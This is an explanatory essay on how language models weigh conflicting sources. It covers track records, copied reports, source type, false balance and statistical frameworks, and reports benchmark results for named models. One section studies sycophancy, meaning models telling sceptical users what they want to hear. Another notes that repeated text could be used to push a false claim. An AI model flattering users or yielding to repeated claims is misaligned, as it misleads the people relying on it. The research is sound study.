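One case concerns a reference binder, LO-0001, that may be in an upper or a lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Suppose one source later reports the upper cabinet (state A) and another reports the lower (state B). The model has to say which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00. In a separate request, it has to say which source was right more often in the past.

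The history-swap effect is the change in the share of choices for B when the two sources exchange track records:

Effect = Pr(choose B when B's source has the better record) − Pr(choose B when A's source has the better record)

If a model chooses the lower cabinet 90% of the time when that cabinet's source has the better record and 20% of the time when it has the worse one, the effect of the record is 70 percentage points. The effect is zero for a model that always chooses the upper cabinet.

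If the two cabinets are equally likely beforehand, the effect should be 100 points. A source that is right in seven of eight cases has a likelihood ratio of (7/8)/(1/8), or 7. A source that is right in four of eight has a ratio of 1, so its report provides no evidence about the location. The location reported by the better source then has a probability of 87.5%, and a sensible reader would choose it every time. Eight cases are a small sample, so the better source's true reliability may be lower than 7/8, but this doesn't change the choice.

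### What changed the models' choices

These are the results for eight of the models on the core cases. All columns except recognition give effects in percentage points.

| Model | Recognised better record | History swap | Evidence quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
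| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records never changed its choice. GPT-6 Sol also identified the better source, and its choice followed the better record in every core case. Recognition errors don't explain the low scores, because the effect stayed small when Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases where a model had ranked the sources correctly. It was 0.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.3 for GPT-5.4.

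The comparison between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Sol isn't quite even, however, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models with reasoning mode off and the commercial models with their providers' own settings. Some of the difference may therefore come from whether the models could reason before answering. The recognition scores also cover a narrow skill. Qwen3.8-27B could rank unequal records but almost never recognised a tie.

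Evidence quality, meaning how completely a record identifies its object, had little effect on any of the twelve models with usable results. The effect ranged from 0.8 to 15.1 points. The models may have failed to discount poor evidence, but there are other possible explanations. A partial identifier may be nearly as good as a full one if no other binder has a similar number. And because the models had to choose A or B, a drop in confidence from 90% to 60% would leave the choice unchanged. This narrow definition of quality also makes the result weak evidence about whether models discount small trials or testimonials.

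A feature's measured effect can also be small because another feature determines most of a model's choices. In the cases that varied evidence quality, Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the sources all had strong records or all had weak ones. The difference in records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, so any other feature could have an average effect of at most 5.7 points. The 4.8-point effect of evidence quality was therefore close to the maximum possible.

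Event time is relevant because a report about 08:00 can't show that something moved after 10:00, and it affected the choices of all eight models in the table. Text order should make no difference, but it changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by almost 44 points, usually in favour of whatever came last. InternVL3.5-14B, one of the smaller models, showed a similarly large effect in favour of whatever came first. When a trusted record settled the matter, all eight models were right at least 96% of the time, so these differences appear mainly when a model has to weigh evidence that leaves the answer open.

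### Why several reports from one origin count once

Wittgenstein described a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the paper to check it. The second copy would contain the story whether or not the story was true, so it adds no evidence.

Suppose there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that someone moved the binder from the upper cabinet to the lower one. A source that is right in seven of eight cases reports that it moved. The odds rise to 7 to 9, a probability of 44%. If a second source with the same record independently checks and agrees, the odds rise to 49 to 9, or 84%. But if the second source only forwards the first source's photograph, the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 44%. Treating the forwarded photograph as a new observation would change the answer from the upper cabinet to the lower.

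Many real sources are only partly independent. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which has to combine overlapping indicators of consciousness, gives the example of two newspapers that rely on the same wire report. Together they provide more evidence than two copies of one newspaper, but less than two independent reports.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a standard formula for how much information correlated reports carry. If k reports have normally distributed errors of equal variance, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the reports carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three reports are equivalent to 3 independent reports if ρ is 0, 1.5 if it is 0.5, and 1 if it is 1. The instruction "Count each source once" is therefore exactly right only when a source's later reports add nothing.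 It made Claude Opus 5.5's and GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities less accurate when each source gave several reports with independent errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested the simpler case of faithful copies. One messenger first relayed a record, then repeated it. A second messenger then relayed the same record, and finally a separate one. The table gives the change in the models' choices at each step, in percentage points.

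| Model | Same messenger repeats the record | Second messenger relays the same record | Second messenger relays a separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

Most of the models distinguished new evidence from copies. Qwen3.5-27B often changed its choice when a separate record appeared but almost completely ignored track records, so a model can evidently use one feature of the evidence well and disregard another.

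Claude Opus 4.7 did worse, because the repetition and the second messenger together moved its choices by 27 points, as much as the new record did. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite error, becoming less likely to accept a report after its messenger repeated it. GPT-6 Sol does take independence into account, since the separate record had a large effect on its choices. Its independence effect in the earlier table was only 0.7 points because the sources' track records had already determined nearly all of its choices in those cases.

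### The kind of source, its popularity and repetition

Sources rarely come with a record of their past reports, so a model often has to rely on the type of source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 do this, using models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families.

Schuster and colleagues created 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings, events and other things. The two tables in a pair differed in one value, such as a date of birth, and both values were plausible. The researchers presented every pair in both orders to control for position. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to each value when the tables had no sources, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured the change. If a model gave table A's value a probability of 50% without sources and 65% once table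 A came from a government agency and table B from a social media user, its preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points.

Government sources ranked first overall, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model's preferences were also transitive, so a model that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

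The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. In Lee's forced choices, by contrast, eight other models all ranked popular consensus last among types of evidence. The two findings are compatible, because a popular account is different from a popular belief, but popularity may well influence a model that would rank it low when asked. Schuster and colleagues found some mismatches of this kind when they compared the models' behaviour with their direct answers about which source was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model significantly preferred one source in its behaviour and the other when asked.

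Repetition could reverse the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

- Two identical tables, each from a different user, shifted preferences by an average of 34 points, and all 13 models now favoured the social media claim.
- Two identical tables from the same user shifted preferences by 30 points, again enough for every model to favour the claim.
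- One table that named both users as its sources shifted preferences by only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for government.

The models responded mainly to the repeated text, rather than to the agreement between users. Two users who agree may be better evidence than one, but one table naming both users had much less effect than two tables showing the same agreement. An operator could exploit this by publishing a false claim several times.

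Repetition affected most models much less in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark than in Schuster and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, which may handle repetition better, but their cases also stated which original record each message came from. Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables without explaining where the copies came from. Someone would need to run both tests on the same models to tell which difference matters.

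### What has changed since 2024

An earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024), suggested that models pay little attention to signs of credibility. Its dataset, ConflictingQA, pairs controversial questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that argue for each answer. The researchers gave models, including LLaMA-2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and recorded which side each model took. A paragraph's win rate was the share of these comparisons in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

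Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs. When they added an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question, the win rate rose substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a neutral tone had little effect or lowered the win rate. Among unedited paragraphs, those more similar to the question also had higher win rates for every model except GPT-4.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and neglect features that people use to judge credibility. The first claim is persuasive, because announcing the topic adds no evidence. The second is less persuasive, because a language model had inserted the references and the research behind the paragraph hadn't changed. A reader who can't check a reference has some reason not to be impressed by it.

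Later work weakens the broader claim that models disregard sources. Schuster and colleagues found a clear preference for institutions, and Zhang and colleagues found that several recent models follow track records closely. But features with no value as evidence, such as text order and repetition, can still change a model's answer. Wan and colleagues also found little match between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and the choices it made. The newer benchmark shows a similar gap between what models recognize and what influences their answers. Neither later study varied relevance, so they don't show whether current models still overrate it.

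### The same conflict in equations and in prose

Scientific findings may appear to conflict when they don't. A paper reporting that a drug raises levels of a protein and another reporting that it lowers them may both be right if they studied different doses or tissues. Before weighing conflicting findings, a model has to work out which of them are comparable.

Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, separated this step from the reasoning that follows. Their puzzles concern laboratories that ran some of the same experiments. A copying accident may have reversed every result in a laboratory's records, so that increases appear as decreases. If laboratories A and B report the same direction for an experiment, the accident reversed both sets of records or neither. If B and C also agree on an experiment, A and C should agree too. If A and C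 disagree, their disagreement contradicts the other two comparisons, and the solver has to find the explanation that fits the most comparisons.

Each of the 48 full puzzles has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. The best solution satisfies 23 constraints, the runner-up satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21. Models received the constraints either directly or as 44 short laboratory reports. In one version of the reports, the runner-up fit expected biology better than the best solution did. Another version removed this advantage but kept the same constraints. The table gives the share of puzzles in which each model found the best solution.

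| Presentation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Prose, with no biological preference | 77% | 79% |
| Prose, with biology favouring the runner-up | 65% | 27% |

Both models did worse with prose. Claude Opus 5 did much worse when biology favoured the runner-up, choosing it 71% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference between the two prose versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

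Part of Claude's difficulty was probably matching the reports. When Zeevi and colleagues asked it to formalise the biology-favoured version, it found the best solution 44% of the time. This rose to 92% when they added that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment, without saying which reports belonged together.

Claude was not obviously wrong to prefer the runner-up. It agreed with expected biology on 15 to 21 more reports, or about eight more experiments. If such expectations are independent and right 70% of the time, eight of them have a combined likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.3)⁸, or nearly 900, which could easily outweigh one more violated constraint. But the prompt allowed for only one inconsistent comparison and the runner-up needed two, so a solver who took that limit as a strict rule should have rejected the runner-up. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following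 the constraints is inherently more scientific.

The models that Mo and colleagues tested gave the supplied text too much weight compared with their background knowledge. Claude Opus 5 may have given it too little here, so a general instruction to trust the text more, or less, would not suit every case.

### If there is no right answer

One objection to these experiments is that an unresolved conflict has no single right answer. The binder might be in either cabinet, and government agencies are sometimes wrong. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking of sources is right in every context. Newspapers ranked above individuals in their results, but they mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

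Zhang and colleagues reply that they test accuracy only on cases with a trusted record. For unresolved cases, they measure how a choice changes between matched versions, without scoring it as right or wrong. They also warn that relying more heavily on a feature doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

This reply works well for text order and exact repetition. Neither is evidence of where the binder is, so neither should change a model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B's 44-point shift in response to text order is therefore a mistake whichever cabinet holds the binder.

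For track records, the direction of the correct change is clear, but its size depends on what a reader believed beforehand. Suppose the 10:00 record puts the binder in the upper cabinet and the chance that someone has moved it since is below one in eight. Even a report from the better source, with its likelihood ratio of 7, would then leave the upper cabinet more likely. A reader could reasonably give the same answer after the sources' records were swapped, which would be an effect of zero. This defence doesn't fit Qwen3.8-27B very well, because its 44-point response to event time means that it often did accept a later report.

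Researchers can also test whether a model's judgements are consistent with each other. If one finding multiplies the odds on a claim by 3 and another by 1/3, seeing both should leave the odds unchanged, provided the findings are independent given whether the claim is true. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this test to pairs of equal and opposite findings. GPT-5.6 Sol's combined judgement differed from the sum of its separate ones by 0.26 decibans (a logarithmic unit of evidence), or a factor of about 1.06 in the odds. For Claude Opus 5, the difference was 1.55 decibans, a factor of about 1.43.

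## Balance in the written answer

A model may weigh the evidence sensibly, reach the right conclusion and still write a misleading answer, because matching verbs and hedges, like equal space, can suggest a close contest where there isn't one. Here is such an answer about the herbal capsule, which had about a 5% chance of working after the trial:

> "Some researchers argue that the capsule does not relieve back pain, citing a trial that found no benefit. Others maintain that it may help, citing dozens of users who report relief. Trials can miss real effects, and testimonials can be unreliable. On balance, the capsule probably does not work."

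The conclusion is right, but "argue" and "maintain" present a trial result and a sales page as two opinions. "Others" obscures that the manufacturer chose the testimonials. The third sentence makes two very different weaknesses sound similar. The earlier sentences don't explain the last one, so a reader may take it for a guess.

A better version states what supports each view:

> "The capsule probably does not work. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a useful effect, people who took it did no better than people who took a placebo. The manufacturer's website has dozens of reports of relief, but back pain often eases by itself, and the site leaves out customers who stayed in pain. A positive trial of the same size would reopen the question."

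In this version, a reader can see why the conclusion follows and what would change it. For example, a positive trial with a likelihood ratio of 16 would raise the capsule's chances from 5% to about 46%. The testimonials still get about as many words as the trial, so equal length was not the earlier version's main fault.

### What balanced presentation does to readers

Psychologists have tested how balanced presentation affects people, often using climate change as the topic. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments in which participants saw statements from people who reject the scientific consensus, either alone or paired with the consensus view. One statement rejecting the consensus was "climate change is not a problem", according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021).

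These statements lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agree. The drop occurred even when the statements were paired with the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian source had any expertise. But participants who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no drop, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved towards the consensus. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* similarly reports that a message about the consensus offset the effect of falsely balanced coverage on perceived agreement.

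Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that telling people how many experts hold each view does not always fully correct the impression of balance created by quoting one expert from each side. In one of his experiments, 393 people each saw a statement about economics and the percentages of an expert panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Some also saw a comment from one economist on each side. For example, 93% of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed, but people who saw comments saw one from each side.

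On the two statements with strong agreement, people who saw the comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the two statements that divided the panel, the comments made little difference. Showing the percentages after the comments instead of before didn't help.

The two sets of results are compatible. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could undo the harm from contrarian claims. Koehler gave everyone the percentages and tested whether conflicting comments still had an effect. He had no group that saw the comments alone, so his results show that the percentages did not remove the effect entirely, but not how much they helped. The effect was modest in his experiments with film reviews, at 0.29 to 0.59 standard deviations, and was largest when participants had to rate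 each comment, which required them to pay attention to it.

Koehler suggests as one possible explanation that people find it hard to adjust for how evidence was selected. His participants knew that he had picked one comment from each side, but they still seem to have given the dissenting comment more weight than one economist in fifty should get. He did not test this explanation directly.

Adding more voices on the stronger side may not be enough either. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) found no benefit from outnumbering science deniers in a discussion, but warning the audience about false balance beforehand did help. For written answers, this suggests saying outright that the evidence is lopsided, and why, instead of leaving readers to infer it from the number of experts on each side. The suggestion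 is tentative because the participants judged human speakers and writers, and people may read a chatbot's answer differently.

### Do sceptical users push models into false balance?

Language models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic model might respond to a climate sceptic by presenting the scientific consensus as one view among several. Cheon (2026) tested three small open models for this false balance in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* and found it in none of them.

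Cheon tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some prompts asked about an established finding, and others stated a common myth as the user's own belief. Cheon wrote four versions of each prompt, which kept the same question but presented the user as neutral, concerned about the issue, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The concerned version served as a control, since a model that reacts to any opinionated user should react to a concerned one too.

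A judge first graded the answers from 0 to 3 for false balance and for fidelity to the consensus. Nearly all the answers got close to the best possible grades, so the scale was too coarse to show small changes. Cheon therefore relied mainly on how often the answers used certain kinds of phrase, and combined the rates into one measure:

False-balance proxy = hedging + two-sided phrasing − assertion of the consensus

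The table shows the results for climate change. The first column of figures compares answers to neutral and strongly sceptical users in a single exchange. The last column comes from conversations in which a user grew more sceptical over five turns. It uses a different score, on which Llama started at 2.63.

| Model | Change in rate of consensus assertion | Pattern in a single exchange | Change in assertiveness over five turns |
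|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.119 | Asserted the consensus more | −0.09 |
| Qwen | +0.054 | Softened its tone but kept its position | −0.22 |
| Mistral | +0.002 | Hardly changed | +0.17 |

Llama's rate of asserting a consensus almost tripled, from 0.066 to 0.185, while its hedging and two-sided phrasing stayed flat. Concern had almost no effect on any of the models. When a judge compared pairs of Llama's answers, the judge also chose the one written for the strong sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

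The proxy can fall even when an answer's two-sided phrasing doesn't change. For example, an answer that scores 0.05 for hedging, 0.10 for two-sided phrasing and 0.07 for assertion has a proxy of 0.08. If assertion rises to 0.19, the proxy falls to −0.04. Cheon deals with this weakness by also reporting the three parts separately. But phrase counts can't show how an answer uses its evidence. A model could write "overwhelming consensus" three times and then give a myth an unrebutted paragraph of its own. The paired comparison doesn't solve this, because the judge was asked about assertion of the consensus and not about the treatment of the other side.

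The models' resistance also varied with the subject and the length of the conversation. Over five turns about climate change, Llama became less assertive about established facts (−0.38) and more assertive in rebutting myths (+0.50), so its average changed little. In single exchanges, strong scepticism made Llama assert the consensus slightly less when rebutting myths about vaccines (−0.050) but more when rebutting myths about climate change (+0.133). Qwen's answers on established facts changed by about the same amount on both subjects. The five-turn figures are rough because those conversations covered only a modest number of items.

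Cheon argues that Mistral held steady for the wrong reason, because it did not detect the user's scepticism. A probe trained on the models' activations perfectly separated neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time in Mistral. This is some evidence that the signal is weaker in Mistral, but it doesn't support the paper's claim that Mistral has no linear representation of scepticism, since 72% is well above chance and Mistral did react after several turns. Perfect separation in the other two models doesn't prove that they represented the user's stance either, because the probe may have detected only the different wording of the sceptical prompts.

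*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) also found few balanced answers. It asked models for a yes or no and a brief explanation. At most 11% of answers were balanced for any combination of topic, model and reasoning setting, and for most combinations none were. Because the prompt asked for a direct answer, the low rates mainly show that the models followed instructions, and may not reflect how they answer in ordinary conversation. When models did avoid a direct answer, it was mostly on abortion and LGBT rights, where much of the disagreement is about values.

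### Questions of fact and questions of value

No experiment can establish how much a parent's freedom to choose matters compared with other children's safety. When people disagree about such values, an answer can reasonably give the main positions equal space. Equal space is misleading on a question of fact if the evidence clearly favours one answer.

A factual question is still factual when politicians disagree about it. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes how media coverage in September 2025 presented the US President's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides. People with different values may disagree about how much risk is acceptable in pregnancy, but whether the drug causes a particular harm should be settled by evidence.

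Many questions contain both kinds of disagreement. Suppose a parent asks, "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" Whether the vaccine prevents measles and whether it causes autism are factual questions with clear answers. How many cases the rule would prevent in a particular district is also a factual question, but the answer may be uncertain. Whether preventing those cases justifies restricting parents' choices is a question of value. With invented figures for the district, an answer might read:

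> "The vaccine prevents measles and does not cause autism. A requirement here would probably prevent 20 to 60 cases a year, and about 200 unvaccinated children would have to leave their schools. Supporters think protecting children who can't be vaccinated justifies this. Opponents think the state shouldn't make schooling depend on a medical decision that belongs to parents."

The answer gives supporters and opponents similar space because both could accept every figure and still disagree. It doesn't give a matching paragraph to the claim that the vaccine causes autism, even though some opponents believe it. It would also be misleading to say that science shows schools should require the vaccine, because that doesn't follow from the figures alone.

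Even a panel of experts can mix disagreements over meaning with disagreements over predictions. Of the economists in Koehler's study, 86% agreed that letting taxis charge more at busy times raises consumer welfare, and 4% disagreed. One dissenter commented that efficiency is not the same as welfare, and that the policy was probably good but some people would lose. This economist seems to have disagreed more about the meaning of "welfare" than about any prediction about taxis, which the percentages don't show.

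### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules about how their models should handle disagreement. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to focus by default on factual accuracy and reliability. It also forbids them from steering users towards an agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Giving a weak view equal space could count as selective emphasis. But a model trying not to omit any view could also describe them all at the same length, producing the false balance that the focus on accuracy should prevent.

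OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions such as "Why does the measles vaccine cause autism?", where a balanced discussion of possible causes would accept the false premise that the vaccine causes autism.

Anthropic's guidance on political even-handedness more closely follows the distinction between facts and values. Anthropic wants its model Claude to be factually accurate on any topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Under this rule, Claude should say directly whether the vaccine is safe and give several perspectives on whether schools should require it.

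In a 2026 post about elections, Anthropic says that it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and analytical rigour. It attributes this principle to *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends. Equal rigour means applying the same tests to every claim, and some claims can fare much better than others. Equal depth is riskier when a political position depends on a factual claim with little support, because a long, respectful account of that claim may make it look stronger than it is.

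Researchers who write instructions for models face the same ambiguity. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) proposes a prompt for systems that answer from retrieved documents. The prompt sensibly instructs the model not to accept a document's conclusion just because the document is longer or uses stronger language, but it also instructs the model to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. This is good advice if "equally" means by the same standards, but a model that takes it literally will count the best testimonial for the herbal capsule as much as the trial. Another prompt, in *ConflictScore* (2026), calls for a cautious report that hedges and considers all perspectives, but doesn't instruct the model to assess which perspective has better support.

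Koehler quotes a clearer rule from the American broadcaster NPR, which tells its journalists that if the evidence on a controversy weighs heavily on one side, they should acknowledge this in their reports. A model can follow that rule and still describe the other side accurately.

Published rules also indicate only what developers intend. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and say the company is still bringing its systems closer to it. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in their developers' own specifications and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Those statements cover behaviour in general, so the result doesn't show how often models break the rules about balance. Developers also face complaints about both one-sided answers and false balance, as raters' objections in *Political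 Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) show.

### When the minority is right

Telling readers what most experts think may suppress a correct minority view. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium, and they were right about most ulcers. A chatbot that gave each theory space in proportion to how many experts supported it would have given the bacterial theory very little.

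The best reply is that weight should follow the evidence, and that consensus is only one indicator of what the evidence supports. Its reliability depends partly on how independently the experts reached their views. By the formula for correlated reports, 100 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as two independent experts. If all 100 rely on the same three trials, an answer should describe those trials. A good new trial that contradicts them deserves attention even if no expert has changed their mind yet.

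Expert consensus is still useful. Most readers can't assess the trials themselves, and language models often assess them badly, as the tests with Cochrane reviews showed. A model that replaced expert opinion with its own reading would therefore make many mistakes. Unlike Marshall and Warren, most people who reject a well-supported consensus are wrong. If a model can't evaluate the evidence, reporting what most experts think and how closely they agree is a sensible fallback.

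Someone writing a good answer about ulcers in 1985 would have said that most doctors blamed acid and stress. They would have added that two researchers had found a bacterium in most of the ulcer patients they examined, that this did not yet prove the bacterium caused ulcers, and that trials of antibiotics could test the idea. In later trials, ulcers came back much less often once treatment had killed the bacterium. A writer following the evidence would have changed the answer after those trials, even if most doctors had not yet changed their minds.

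## Mixing statistical frameworks

Frequentist inference, treated earlier as a single framework, contains two rival schools. R. A. Fisher developed one in the 1920s, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the other in 1933. With Bayesian inference, that makes three frameworks a language model can confuse.

In another invented trial of the herbal capsule, 100 people with back pain take the capsule for one month and a placebo for another, in random order. Their pain scores, out of 100, average 4 points lower on the capsule. The difference has a standard deviation of 20 points across people, so the standard error of the average difference is 20/√100, or 2 points. The average difference is therefore two standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.046.

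### Three ways to read one trial

Fisher used the p-value as a graded measure of how badly the data fit the tested hypothesis, here that the capsule does nothing. A smaller p-value means a worse fit, and 0.046 means almost the same as 0.054. Fisher suggested 0.05 as a convenient cut-off, but in his approach the size of the p-value is informative on both sides of it. His approach also doesn't use a specific alternative hypothesis, so a small p-value counts against "no effect" without supporting any particular effect.

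Neyman and Pearson wanted a rule for making decisions. Before seeing any data, the researcher specifies an alternative hypothesis and fixes two error rates: α, the false-positive rate, and β, the false-negative rate. With α at 0.05, the capsule trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 5.6 points (its power), so β for that benefit is 20%. The researcher rejects "no effect" if p is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.046 and one of 0.0001 lead to the same decision, because the error rates describe how the rule performs over many trials, not how strong the evidence is in this one.

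A Bayesian starts with a prior. Suppose it is a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that small benefits and harms are both plausible and large ones are not. Combining this prior with the trial data gives a 92% probability that the capsule reduces pain. Someone with a different prior would get a different probability from the same data.

| Framework | What the trial supports | What it does not support |
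|---|---|---|
| Fisher | "If the capsule did nothing, about 5% of such trials would show a difference at least this large." | "There is a 5% chance that the capsule does nothing." |
| Neyman and Pearson | "We reject 'no effect', using a rule that wrongly rejects it 5% of the time." | "There is a 5% chance that this rejection is a mistake." |
| Bayesian | "Given this prior, there is a 92% chance that the capsule reduces pain." | "There is a 92% chance, whatever one believed beforehand." |

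The unsupported statement about Neyman and Pearson's rule is easy to mistake for the supported one. In the first capsule example, which had a 20% prior and 80% power, a positive result raised the capsule's chances only to 80%, so one in five such rejections would be a mistake.

### Confidence and credible intervals

Confidence intervals cause the same confusion. The 95% confidence interval for the capsule's benefit runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the interval varies from one repetition of the experiment to the next, while the true value stays the same. Over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, but any single interval, once calculated, either contains it or doesn't.

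A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. With the prior above, it runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. The prior and the trial are equally precise, so the Bayesian estimate falls halfway between zero and 4. The confidence interval excludes zero and the credible interval includes it, although both are calculated correctly.

With a completely flat prior, the credible interval would have the same endpoints as the confidence interval, which is probably one reason people give confidence intervals the Bayesian reading. They often get a number a Bayesian could have reached, but they have assumed a flat prior without saying so, and that prior treats a 50-point benefit as just as plausible beforehand as a 1-point benefit.

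### When the frameworks disagree

Different priors can produce much larger disagreements. To compare "no effect" with "some effect", a Bayesian can calculate a Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses, averaged over the effects each allows. Let n be the number of patients, σ the standard deviation of their differences, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect under the alternative, again centred on zero. If there is no effect, the observed average has variance σ²/n. Under the alternative, its variance is σ²/n + τ². Dividing the first density by the second, at an average z standard errors from zero, gives

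Bayes factor for no effect = √(1 + r) · exp(−z²r / (2(1 + r))), where r = nτ²/σ².

The table keeps σ at 20 points, τ at 2 points and z at 1.96, so every row has a p-value of 0.05. The last column starts from a 50% prior probability of no effect.

| Patients | r | Average benefit (points) | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 35% |
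| 10,000 | 100 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.039 | 14.7 | 94% |

In the largest trial, a frequentist using the 5% cut-off rejects "no effect", while the Bayesian becomes fairly confident that there is no effect. Statisticians call this disagreement Lindley's paradox. With a million patients, the standard error is only 0.02 points, so an average of 0.039 is unusual if the capsule does nothing. But it is even more unusual under the alternative, where about 98% of the possible effects are further from zero than 0.039.

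A frequentist can fairly object that the Bayesian chose to put half the prior probability on an effect of exactly zero, and also chose τ. If τ were 0.02 points instead of 2, r would be 1 for the million patients and the Bayes factor would return to 0.54. The Bayesian can reply that 5% is a poor error rate for such an enormous trial, which has enough data for a much stricter one. Neyman and Pearson's theory allows a stricter rate, since it leaves the choice of α to the researcher. Both sides should agree that a benefit of 0.04 points on a 100-point scale isn't worth paying for.

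The formula also limits how strongly a p-value of 0.05 can count against "no effect". At z = 1.96, the Bayes factor is at least about 0.47 for any value of r. If the prior odds are even, the probability of no effect therefore stays above 30%.

Another disagreement concerns the researcher's plans. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin, gets nine heads and three tails, and wants to know whether it favours heads. If she had planned exactly 12 tosses, the one-sided p-value is the probability of nine or more heads in 12 fair tosses, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, it is the probability of at least nine heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 tosses include at most two tails, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 0.033. The tosses are the same in both cases, but only the second p-value is below 0.05.

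A Bayesian would draw the same conclusion under either plan. If θ is the coin's chance of landing heads, the probability of the data is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The 220 and the 55 cancel out of every likelihood ratio. For example, the tosses favour a coin with a 75% chance of heads over a fair one by 4.8 to 1 under both plans.

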